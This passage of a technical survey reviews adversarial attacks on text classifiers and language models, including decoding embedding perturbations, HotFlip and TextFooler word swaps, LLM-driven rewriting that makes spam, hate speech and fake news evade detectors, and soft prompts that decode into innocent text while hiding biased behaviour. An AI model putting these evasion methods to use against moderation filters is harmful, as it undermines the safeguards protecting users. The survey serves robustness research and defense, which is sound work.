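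Two control experiments on IMDB make the result harder to interpret. When the perturbation pointed at words picked at random from the ten nearest, the error was 6.69%. When it pointed only in the best direction, the error was 6.64%, hardly better than the 6.74% for random noise. A step towards one word is the easiest perturbation for a person to read, but it lost more than half of the benefit. The good results came from mixtures of up to ten directions, and the decoded word describes only the largest part of each mixture.

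### "This" to "that", and "better" to "worse"

Sato and colleagues decoded their perturbations into words in two ways. For some sentences, they showed the word that the perturbation at each position pointed towards most strongly. They also made complete adversarial texts by finding the largest perturbation, replacing the word at that position with the one it pointed to, and checking whether the classifier changed its answer.

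One of these texts is a hostile review of a film it calls "this sorry movie". Changing "this" to "that" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. The new text is fluent and still plainly negative, so it is a genuine adversarial example. It shows that the prediction was fragile, since a word with no sentiment could change it, but the reason for that fragility is less clear. The review also praises another film for its plot, actors and effects, so the classifier may already have been undecided.

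The predicted label of another review changed from positive to negative when "The essence of this film" became "The essence from THIS film". The new text can be read as words and is still favourable, but it is not fluent. In the grammar task, the model stopped marking the error in "having choose such good places" when "choose" became "choosing", which is just as wrong.

In the word-by-word display, the perturbation of "better" in a favourable review pointed to "worse". This replacement is readable, but the review may no longer be favourable after it, in which case a classifier would be right to change its answer and the perturbation would not be adversarial. The grammar example beside it has the same problem. A learner had written "practise" where "play" was correct, and the perturbation pointed from "practise" to "play". That replacement would correct the mistake, so the label "error" would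 no longer apply.

Such cases are to be expected, because the quickest way to raise the loss on the original label is often to change what the text means. Restricting perturbations to nearby words does not prevent this, since words with opposite meanings tend to have similar vectors. Still, the display has some diagnostic value, because it suggests that the model has learned that "better" and "worse" push its prediction in opposite directions. The unrestricted perturbations were much less informative when each was decoded as the word in the closest direction. For example, the perturbation of "Practise" pointed to "UNFORTUNETELY", and that of the end-of-text marker pointed to "Analyze".

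Sato and colleagues call their adversarial texts typical, but they do not report what share of decoded swaps changed a prediction, and they did not ask readers to judge the texts. The examples show that the method can produce adversarial text, but not how often it does.

### One neighbour for each word

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, objected that a weighted sum can push a word towards some neighbours and away from others, and that it perturbs every word in the text. Their alternative, sparsified projected gradient descent (SPGD), first computes the unrestricted perturbation $r_i$ for each word. It then compares $r_i$ with the unit directions to the word's 15 nearest neighbours, picks the direction $u_i^*$ with the largest dot product, and keeps only the part of $r_i$ that lies along it:

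$$\hat r_i = (r_i \cdot u_i^*) \, u_i^*$$

In the running example, $r = (0.3, 0.4)$. Its dot product is 0.3 with $(1, 0)$ and 0.4 with $(0, 1)$, so the method projects $r$ onto the second direction, giving $(0, 0.4)$. This step points at exactly one word, but to a first approximation it raises the loss by $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ instead of 2.5. The formula moves a word away from its chosen neighbour only if $r_i$ points away from all 15 neighbours.

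The other half of the method is sparsification, which keeps the largest perturbations in the text and sets the rest to zero. Barham and Feizi got their best results with 75% sparsity. At that setting, their algorithm keeps only the largest quarter of the perturbations, but according to their written description it would remove only the smallest quarter. The algorithm matches the more natural reading of "75% sparsity", but it still leaves about 60 words perturbed in an average IMDB review.

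They adapted the code of Sato and colleagues and tested all three methods on IMDB. They measured how natural the resulting text was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model gives to each word. A perplexity of 118 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 118 equally likely words. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.93, and the last column shows how much each method added.

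| Training | Test accuracy | Added perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.69% | none |
| Any direction | 93.58% | 4.60 |
| Weighted directions (iAdvT-Text) | 93.58% | 5.93 |
| One direction, largest steps only (SPGD) | 93.54% | 1.09 |

The accuracies are practically equal, since the 0.04-point difference amounts to ten reviews. Each is also the best of at least five runs, which doesn't show how much the runs varied. This result fits poorly with the control in which a single best direction did hardly better than noise. Barham and Feizi used a larger step ($\epsilon$ of 25), more neighbours and sparsification, any of which could account for the difference.

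The perplexity figures probably don't measure how fluent the decoded text is. The unrestricted method perturbs every word, so a full decoding would replace every word in the review and raise perplexity by far more than 4%. The small increases make sense if Barham and Feizi fed the perturbed vectors directly to the language model, in which case perplexity measures how much the perturbation disturbs that model. SPGD perturbs about a quarter as many words as the unrestricted method and adds about a quarter as much perplexity, so sparsification might explain the whole improvement. Barham and Feizi did not report perplexity with projection alone.

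The evidence on the decoded text is a set of coloured displays in which SPGD changes far fewer words than the other two methods and leaves the grammar mostly intact. Barham and Feizi chose the additional examples in their appendix at random, but they did the judging themselves. They found that SPGD seldom reversed the meaning of a review, while the other two methods sometimes made it hard to tell the correct label.

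They showed that a perturbation can be much easier to decode without losing its benefit for training, at least for one LSTM on one dataset. Their table doesn't support their conclusion that more realistic adversarial examples make better regularisers, because the added perplexity varies by a factor of five while accuracy stays the same.

### Too short a step to reach another word

Barham and Feizi also mention that the best settings for all three methods leave each perturbed vector closer to the original word than to any other. Decoding each vector to its nearest word therefore returns the original text. When a perturbation is described as changing "better" to "worse", the vector has moved toward "worse" but is still closest to "better".

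These steps are short. An $\epsilon$ of 15 spread evenly over 239 words moves each word by roughly 1, provided the directions are close to perpendicular. If the vectors have the same scale as those of Miyato and colleagues, where the nearest neighbours of "great" were about 9 away, the classifier trains on a version of "better" that has moved perhaps a tenth of the way to "worse". This may be why keeping the label "positive" does no harm. The short step also limits what the decoded word can explain, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the original word, and the slope may be quite different at the neighbour. The only way to find out the effect of the swap is to make it and run the model, as Sato and colleagues did for their adversarial texts.

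Perturbations studied in transformers can also be too small to turn one token into another. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) later compared all 30,522 token vectors of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, using the largest difference in any one coordinate as the distance. The closest two tokens were 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106. The paper studied perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3% to 7% of the smallest distance and 1% to 2% of the median.

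In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, on six tasks in succession and perturbed its word vectors with several gradient steps. When they decoded the perturbed vectors to the nearest words, no token changed on any task. The perturbations still affected training, and the final average score rose slightly, from 55.2 to 55.9.

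A perturbation too small to change the decoded words can also alter what a trained model writes. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts the vectors of a prompt so that a language model continues it with less toxic text. An outside service scores the toxicity, so the method has no gradient to follow and has to estimate one. It adds random noise to the prompt vectors many times, measures how the toxicity score changes, and averages the noise vectors weighted by those changes. Fewer than four steps are usually enough. The adjusted vectors still decode to exactly the words of the original prompt, so reading the decoded prompt would not reveal the change.

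Attackers who need actual text must find another way to move between discrete words. *TextGrad* (2022) replaces the choice of words with a continuous optimization problem, solves it with gradients, and then samples words from the solution. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) also uses gradients to search for fluent adversarial text, and reports cutting one model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%. Both attacks output text, so nobody has to interpret a shifted vector.

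### Learned prompts that decode into the wrong text

Researchers met the decoding problem again in prompt tuning, which adapts a large language model to a task without changing its weights. The developer trains only a short series of vectors, called a soft prompt, which the model receives before the input. Training adjusts these vectors to lower the loss, whereas an adversarial perturbation raises it. Nothing keeps the vectors close to those of actual words, but they have the same number of coordinates, so they can seem readable as an instruction.

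*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) gives the first results of reading learned prompt vectors as their nearest vocabulary words. The five words nearest to a learned vector were usually related in meaning, unlike those nearest to random vectors, and the names of the classes often appeared among them. When the vectors were trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, roughly a fifth of which concern nature and science, words such as "science" and "technology" came up often. However, the nearest words made little sense when read in order.

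Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, then showed that even sensible text would prove little. They chose a text in advance and searched for a soft prompt that solves a task while decoding into that text. Their search minimised

$$L(p) + \gamma \, \mathrm{dist}(p, p_d)$$

where $L(p)$ is the loss on the task with soft prompt $p$, the second term is the squared distance from $p$ to the word vectors of the chosen text $p_d$, averaged over its words, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. They used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks, some of them instructions for other tasks and some of them random sentences. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the five tasks included sentiment and news topics.

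In nearly every case they found such a prompt. On four of the five tasks, the decoded words overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or more, and accuracy fell by an average of 2% or less relative to an unconstrained prompt. One prompt sorted AG News articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, yet decoded perfectly into an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts that decoded into a true description of the task did no better than those that decoded into irrelevant text. The loss of accuracy was also smaller in larger models, at 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest.

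A vector decodes to the word whose own vector is nearest, so infinitely many vectors decode to the same word. A deep network can respond very differently to two of them. As a result, for almost any text and almost any behaviour, there is a prompt close to the text that produces the behaviour. Khashabi and colleagues point out that someone could abuse this. A company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applications that decodes into a harmless description of the task but disadvantages a minority group.

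The same argument applies to adversarial perturbations, which stay inside the region of the original word. The experiment also shows clearly that a text can be fluent without being an explanation, since the decoded texts were fluent by construction and unrelated to the task.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, proposed two similar criteria for judging prompts. A prompt is faithful if its decoded text has the same effect on the model as the vectors, and scrutable if people can understand the text. They guaranteed faithfulness by searching only among actual words, and tried to obtain scrutability by rewarding low perplexity. With five-word prompts for a sentiment task, this reward lowered accuracy from 81% to 71% and changed the prompt from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which is no easier to understand.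 When they rewarded only low perplexity, the search found repetitive strings and accuracy dropped to 50%, the level of guessing. Their language models were small and old, but the result is a reason to be cautious about SPGD's perplexity figures too, since a low score doesn't mean that a person can read the text.

### Asking the model what a vector means

The more successful recent methods use a language model to describe the vectors in ordinary sentences instead of looking for the nearest words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, run the model on a soft prompt and copy the internal vectors it produces into a second run. The input to that run is a list of descriptions of other tasks, which the model continues with a new description. For a prompt trained on film reviews, the output described the task as identifying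 whether the sentiment was positive or negative. Prompts with higher accuracy on their task gave more accurate descriptions.

Ramati and colleagues also tried to find out what the model had learned from the task. Some words in SNLI's sentence pairs are accidental clues because they occur with a certain label more often than they should. Ramati and colleagues asked for descriptions of the features that the model uses for each label, and counted the clue words in them. The model tended to predict a label too often when one of its clue words appeared, but showed no such bias on average when none did. This is closer to an explanation of the model's decisions than anything in the work on perturbations, but it is a correlation, and nobody altered the descriptions to see whether the predictions would change.

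Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran a more direct test. They added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and trained only its vector, so that using the word to ask for a kind of answer produced, for example, flattery or a single sentence. They then had the model describe the word, replaced the word with that description in the prompt, and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. Across seven behaviours, the trained vector closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. A long description, which a stronger model had compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%, and the first one-word synonym closed only 25%. Decoding a perturbation into a single replacement word will therefore probably lose much of its effect too.

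Some of the synonyms worked without making sense to people, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for the word it had learned for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave shorter replies. "Lack" is an ordinary English word that reproduces part of the vector's effect, but a reader would not guess that it shortens answers.

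Training can make vectors easier to read. The vectors in *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) summarise the answer that a language model would give to a query. When training included a penalty for failing to reconstruct that answer, over 81% of the vectors decoded into a valid continuation of the query, as judged by another language model. Without the penalty, the vectors still worked well for their main purpose, but almost none decoded into anything valid. Sato and colleagues, and Barham and Feizi, restricted the directions of the perturbations, but neither group trained a model to produce perturbations that decode well.

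Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a translator instead. They made soft prompts for hundreds of tasks and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to turn each one into a written instruction. On unseen tasks, the original model prompted with these translations reached about 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for the method of Ramati and colleagues. The score is low partly because written instructions are limited, since the official task descriptions did only slightly better than the translations.

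The translations were fluent even when they were wrong. Given a soft prompt for rating films on a five-step scale, the translator produced an instruction for sorting messages into invitations, requests to repost and general information. Because Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translator on descriptions of tasks, even a correct translation identifies only the task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and not which words in a review the model relies on.

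## Replacing words in the text itself

Every candidate in a word-replacement attack is already text, so the attack never has to convert a vector back into words. The hard part is searching through the candidates. *TextAttack* (2020), a software package that reimplements published attacks, divides each attack into four parts. The goal defines what counts as success, usually any wrong label. The transformation lists the permitted replacements for each word. The constraints rule out some of the resulting texts, and the search method determines which of the remaining texts to try and in what order.

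One attack in the package allows eight possible replacements for each word, changes at most 20% of the words, never changes a word twice and leaves function words such as "the" alone. In the ten-word film review about dollar rental night, it could change at most two words. Even if it could choose those two from all ten, the limit would cut the number of possible texts from $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, to 2,961.

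The transformation and the constraints together define the perturbation set, and the search determines how much of that set the attacker tries. Attacks usually differ in several of the four parts at once, so their success rates are hard to compare.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, write the conditions for a valid adversarial text $X'$ as

$$F(X') \neq F(X), \qquad H(X') = H(X), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(X', X) \geq \epsilon$$

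where $F$ is the classifier's label, $H$ the label a person would give and $\mathrm{Sim}$ a measure of similarity in meaning. No program can compute $H$ during a search, so the similarity score and the other constraints have to stand in for it, and how well they do so is a separate question.

### HotFlip: choosing a word by its gradient

The quickest way to find a promising replacement uses the same gradient as the vector perturbations. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) began with one-hot vectors. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ subtracts 1 in the position for $a$ and adds 1 in the position for $b$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by the difference between those two entries of the gradient. Because a one-hot vector does nothing except select a word vector from the lookup table, the chain rule gives an equivalent score in terms of word vectors:

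$$\text{score}(a \to b) = (v_b - v_a) \cdot \nabla_{v_a} L$$

An attacker can estimate how much replacing a word would change the classifier's loss by subtracting the old word's vector from the new one and taking the dot product of the result with the gradient of the loss. A perturbation of the word vector can go in any direction within its size limit, but a replacement must land exactly on another word's vector.

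Suppose again that the gradient at a word is $(3, 4)$, and that the steps from it to three possible replacements are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(-2, 1)$. Their scores are 3, 8 and −2, so the attacker would choose the second replacement. Sato and colleagues also multiplied the gradient by the step towards each neighbouring word, but they first scaled every step to length 1. HotFlip keeps the full length, so a word twice as far away in the same direction gets twice the score. Papernot and colleagues had compared only the signs of the coordinates, ignoring their size.

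One forward and one backward pass through the model can score every word in the vocabulary as a replacement at every position. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, testing the same swaps one at a time on an average IMDB review would take about seven million forward passes. To change several words, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising altered texts at each stage and computes a new gradient for each.

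They developed the method mainly for classifiers that read individual characters. For one AG News item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). Replacing whole words was harder. They tested this on a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, trained to classify the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews. They required the old and new word to have similar vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech, and they didn't replace function words. With one or two replacements, they found adversarial versions of only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the network had classified correctly. One of these sentences was "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable." Changing "good" to "terrific" changed the prediction, although the sentence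 is as hostile as before.

### Where the linear estimate fails

The score assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the old word to the new one. This is reasonable for the short steps in adversarial training, but a replacement word usually lies much farther away. The score also favours distant words, for which the estimate is least reliable.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the gradient's estimated ranking of swaps with the true ranking on a retrieval model. The gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Because the gradient is much better for shortlisting swaps than for choosing one, later attacks based on HotFlip run the model on the top few candidates and keep the one that works best, as *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) describes.

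The estimate also depends on where the gradient is taken. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) first replaced the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and took the gradient there. In the same computing time, this found more of the swaps that change a prediction than taking the gradient at the original word did, possibly because the gradient at the original word depends on that word's own effect on the model, while the mask is more neutral. However, this method needs a separate forward and backward pass for every position in the text.

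A developer can deliberately make the gradient misleading. In an experiment from *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), HotFlip changed an ordinary sentiment model's prediction with a single replacement on 31.7% of texts. After a modification that drew the attack to the first word of each text, a similar share, 31.4%, needed two replacements because the first was wasted. Such a model would look more robust in a test with HotFlip, but it may be no better protected against an attacker who doesn't use gradients.

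### Searching with only the model's answers

An outsider attacking a commercial filter has no access to the model's gradients, but may be able to see the probability of each class. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. The algorithm keeps 60 altered versions of the text. In each round, it selects pairs of versions, favouring those with a higher probability of the wrong label. It combines each pair by taking each word at random from one or the other, then replaces one more word in each result.

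The attack replaces each word it changes with a near neighbour from a set of word vectors. Alzantot and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together, so that the attack would not swap "good" for "bad". The attack then uses a language model to discard neighbours that fit the context poorly, and keeps the remaining word that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

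They attacked an LSTM with 90% accuracy on IMDB, using reviews cut to 100 words. For 97% of the attacked reviews (the attack success rate), the search found a version that changed the prediction, with 14.7% of the words replaced on average. Since they attacked only reviews that the model had classified correctly, this corresponds to an accuracy under attack of about 3%. In one review that condemned a film's "terrible acting, terrible plot", replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and a few other words with near-synonyms made the prediction positive.

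The attack on SNLI targeted a simpler network and altered only the second sentence of each pair. Its success rate fell to 70%, with 23% of the words changed. These sentences average nine words, and the attack could change at most 25% of them, so it was usually limited to two words. In one pair, replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the prediction from entailment to contradiction.

To test how much the population-based search mattered, Alzantot and colleagues also attacked IMDB reviews by making one replacement after another, with the same rules for choosing words but no population. Success dropped to 52% and the share of changed words rose to 19%. This simpler search can't undo a poor early replacement, whereas a population still contains versions of the text without it.

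*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the most widely used attack, which never revisits a word it has replaced. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the probability of the correct label drops, then works through the words from the most to the least influential. For each word, it considers up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech and uses a separate model to discard those that change the sentence's meaning too much. If any of the remaining candidates change the prediction, the attack chooses the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and goes on to the next word.

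The number of queries grows only linearly with the text's length. But the ranking can be wrong, because deleting a word may have a different effect from replacing it, and two words may matter only in combination.

In the 2019 experiments, TextFooler cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words. BERT was somewhat more robust, but its accuracy still fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed, or about 13 words in a review of average length. On the much shorter Rotten Tomatoes snippets, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with 16.7% of the words changed, or three or four words per snippet.

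Synonym lists ignore context, so a replacement can be a synonym of the wrong sense of a word. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, instead used BERT's original training task, predicting hidden words, to propose replacements that fit the whole sentence. They left the word they wanted to replace visible, which tends to keep the suggestions closer to it in meaning. If the last word of "I like the cat" were hidden, "dog" would be as good a guess as "cat". A single pass gives suggestions for every position. But a word that fits the context can still mean the opposite of the original, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove opposites.

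They compared the three attacks on BERT classifiers. Before the attacks, accuracy was 90.9% on IMDB, 94.2% on AG News and 89.4% on SNLI. On SNLI, the attacks again changed only the second sentence.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | Masked model | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
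| AG News | Genetic | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG News | Masked model | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| SNLI | Genetic | 14.7% | 20.8% | 613 |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| SNLI | Masked model | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |

The genetic attack looks weak here, even though its search is the most thorough. It could choose from only eight words per position, compared with up to 50 for TextFooler, and could change only a limited share of the words. Its IMDB result also comes from only 50 reviews. The masked model's advantage in accuracy is small and disappears on SNLI, but it needed fewer changes and queries on all three datasets.

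### How much a single word can do

Some of these attacks changed more words than necessary. Xu and colleagues examined the successful TextFooler attacks on their own BERT classifiers and found that only one word had changed in 17.0% of the adversarial texts for AG News and 49.2% of those for Rotten Tomatoes. The same word often worked in many texts. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news.

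Xu and colleagues therefore measured the power of each word in the vocabulary. They define $\kappa(w)$ as the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction changes when the word $w$ replaces some word in the text. The robustness of the classifier to single-word changes is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. An exact calculation has to put every word in every position of every text, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for Rotten Tomatoes.

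$\rho$ was 90.9% for AG News and 83.8% for Rotten Tomatoes. Even at 90.9%, about 2,700 words in a vocabulary of about 30,000 can each change the label of an average news item if put in the right place. On AG News, 95% of all words could each change the prediction for at least 6.5% of texts, and on Rotten Tomatoes for at least 12.4%. The top 0.1%, about 30 words, could change the prediction for up to 38.7% of texts on AG News and 49.4% on Rotten Tomatoes.

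These measurements do not account for fluency or meaning, so they overstate the number of true adversarial examples. For example, a classifier should change its answer when "dreadful" replaces "wonderful". In a separate attack, the researchers used only the 50 most powerful words and counted a success only if a sentence-comparison model rated the old and new texts above 0.8 for similarity. It still succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of Rotten Tomatoes texts, while TextFooler succeeded on 65.2% and 72.4% under the same rule. TextFooler's original results for BERT correspond to success rates of about 87% on both datasets, so the stricter similarity rule probably explains much of the difference.

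The study appeared in the journal *Expert Systems* in July 2025. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an article from MIT's news service (Chandler, 2025), explains why such tests matter to companies. A bank, for example, may use a text classifier to check that its customer-service chatbot never gives financial advice. The article also states that a tenth of 1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. The researchers measured the share of texts that a powerful word can flip, which is not quite the same thing, because many other words may be able to flip the same texts.

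Retraining the classifier on single-word changes lowered the attack's success rate on AG News from 82.7% to 33.7%. Although the paper is recent, its main experiments used BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

Enhos and colleagues also used swaps that work repeatedly. They scored word swaps for sentiment classifiers in advance and applied the highest-scoring ones first. Their attack succeeded on 99.70% of texts with an average of 27.49 queries, about 30% fewer than the closest competing attack. The swaps often work in only one direction. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make a favourable review look negative, but the reverse change need not make a negative review look favourable. Enhos and colleagues attribute this partly to how rare some words are in the reviews, which suggests that the classifiers respond to more than a word's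 meaning.

### Do larger classifiers resist?

In research on larger models, some attacks replace individual characters or words, some add a string of tokens, and some let a language model rewrite the entire text. A model that resisted every possible rewriting would also resist word substitution, since substituting words is one way to rewrite a text. But a successful rewriting does not show that a few substitutions would have worked, so the success rates of the two kinds of attack can't be compared directly.

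Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, tested small changes to characters and words. They ran existing attacks on classifiers of different sizes across four misinformation detection tasks, with about 400 texts to attack in each. The larger models were often more vulnerable, with attacks on Gemma, a language model from Google, up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. In one example, a smaller recurrent network trained to detect propaganda was 95% certain of its decision on a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left". The masked-model attack reversed that decision by changing "Despite" to "Given", after trying 26 versions.

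The most systematic study of how model size affects robustness is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, final version 2025). Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned two families of language models as classifiers: Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. Their main attack appends ten tokens to the text and improves them step by step. Like the later versions of HotFlip, it uses the gradient to shortlist changes and then tests them on the model. It leaves the original text intact, so it is neither word substitution nor rewriting.

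Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. For Pythia on IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, the attack succeeded more often as the model grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Size made no difference on the task of picking the longer of two words. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones did better on IMDB and on judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmless, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found some improvement with size under word substitution. That study is closer to the question here, but it doesn't settle it because Gemma showed the opposite result.

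In all their experiments, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more computation, so a success rate is meaningful only alongside how much computation the attacker used. In a 2026 study of models that score texts, Tamber and colleagues also found that robustness could look misleadingly strong if the attacker had too few attempts. They allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidate texts per round. The edits were simple changes to characters and words, token swaps in the style of HotFlip, or suggestions from a masked model.

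Attacks on scoring models have a different goal. An attack on a search system succeeds if an irrelevant passage rises to first place, and an attack on a reward model succeeds if a rejected answer scores higher than the preferred one. Tamber and colleagues argue that success is therefore easier to define than in open-ended generation, because irrelevant text at the top of the results is unwanted whatever it contains. These results also differ from those of synonym attacks on a classifier because, although each edit is small, hundreds of them may leave little of the original passage. Tamber and colleagues also inserted whole sentences, and found that training against word swaps left the models vulnerable to them.

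### Prompted models and free rewriting

A large language model can classify text without any training on the task if the user describes the classes in a prompt. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked two 2024 models used this way, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The tasks were detecting spam (with two datasets), hateful or offensive speech, toxic comments and fake news. The researchers attacked only harmful texts that the model had classified correctly, and tried to make each one look harmless.

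Their attack adapts to the target by using one language model to explain why the target chose its label and others to plan and write a new version of the text from that explanation. Another model checks that the meaning is roughly the same. If the target still gives the right label or the meaning has changed too much, the process repeats, up to eight times. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 47% to 52% of spam, 65% of fake news, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hateful or offensive messages. Against Llama-3-70B, success ranged from 61% on one spam dataset to 100% on fake news.

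An older method, which also uses a language model but follows a fixed list of changes such as typos, synonyms and simple paraphrases, succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts for either GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B. This result shows that both models tolerate unguided edits. It doesn't show whether they would withstand a thorough search for the most damaging synonyms, because the older method does not work out what the particular model relies on or search through thousands of candidates as the genetic attack does.

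The high figures for rewriting also need some caution, because language models checked whether the meaning was preserved. When Sultana and colleagues read some of the texts themselves, they found that Llama-3-70B had given high similarity scores to much shorter versions that kept only fragments of the original. This problem mainly affected a simpler form of the attack. They recommend GPT-4o as the checker.

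*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) also tests free rewriting, but with a fixed set of texts. Services that offer several models often classify each request, for example as mathematics, code or general text, before sending it to a suitable model. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o disguise 500 mathematics problems as programming tasks, with "mathematics" still the correct label. The easy version uses programming vocabulary, the medium version also changes the structure of the problem, and the hard version presents it as a different kind of document, such as a bug report.

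| Classifier | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Nano, prompted | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B with a trained classifier | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0% |

The disguises barely affected GPT-5, from 2025, until they changed the whole genre of the text. GPT-5-Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, was already much less accurate at medium difficulty, which suggests that more capable models resist the disguises better. But nobody adjusted the disguises in response to GPT-5's answers, so its 98% is accuracy on a difficult test set rather than accuracy under attack. An attacker who could try again after each failure would probably do better. The attack on GPT-4o had up to eight further attempts per text, so the two sets of results don't show whether GPT-5 is more robust than GPT-4o.

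The last row of the table is for a small network that Chen and colleagues trained on the internal vectors of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It recognised 86.9% of the same problems when they were not disguised. A simpler method, which trains no network, compares the average size of the internal vectors, and how much that size varies, with typical values for each class. It kept 92.3% accuracy on the easy version and 80.7% on the medium one, but also fell to zero on the hard one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trained network had learned to separate the classes partly by vocabulary, so that programming words were enough to change how it classified a problem. The table does not include Qwen3-32B answering the disguised problems from a prompt, so the comparison with GPT-5 cannot separate the effect of prompting from that of the underlying model.

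## Whether training on perturbed vectors protects against replaced words

Replacing a word moves the classifier's input from one word vector to another. Training on perturbed vectors can protect against this if the perturbations cover the substitutes' vectors. Miyato and colleagues and Sato and colleagues used small perturbations that fell well short of the nearest other word's vector. Later methods cover larger regions, and how well they work depends on the region, the attack, and whether the defender knows which substitutes the attacker will use.

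### Ball, box and hull

Suppose each word has a short list of permitted substitutes. Gradient methods need a continuous region to search, so the defender must choose one to represent the list. A ball contains every point within a fixed distance of the original word's vector. An axis-aligned box lets each coordinate take any value between the lowest and highest found among the word and its substitutes, independently of the other coordinates. The convex hull contains only the weighted averages of the listed vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The hull of two words is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle.

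Consider a classifier with two-dimensional word vectors that calls a one-word review positive if $x + y - 1.5$ is above zero. The review is "dull", at $(1, 0)$, and the only permitted substitute is "boring", at $(0, 1)$. Both words score −0.5, so no attack can succeed. The hull is the segment between them, where every point also scores −0.5, so checking it gives the right answer. The box is the square with opposite corners $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and checking it gives a false alarm because the score is 0.5 at $(1, 1)$, where no word lies.

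A ball around "dull" needs a radius of 1.41 to include "boring", but it then also includes $(2, 1)$, where the score is 1.5. A radius below 0.35 causes no false alarm but leaves out the one word that an attacker could use. Training on too large a region forces the classifier to fit points that no text can produce, which may reduce its accuracy, while too small a region leaves it untrained on the words an attacker will use.

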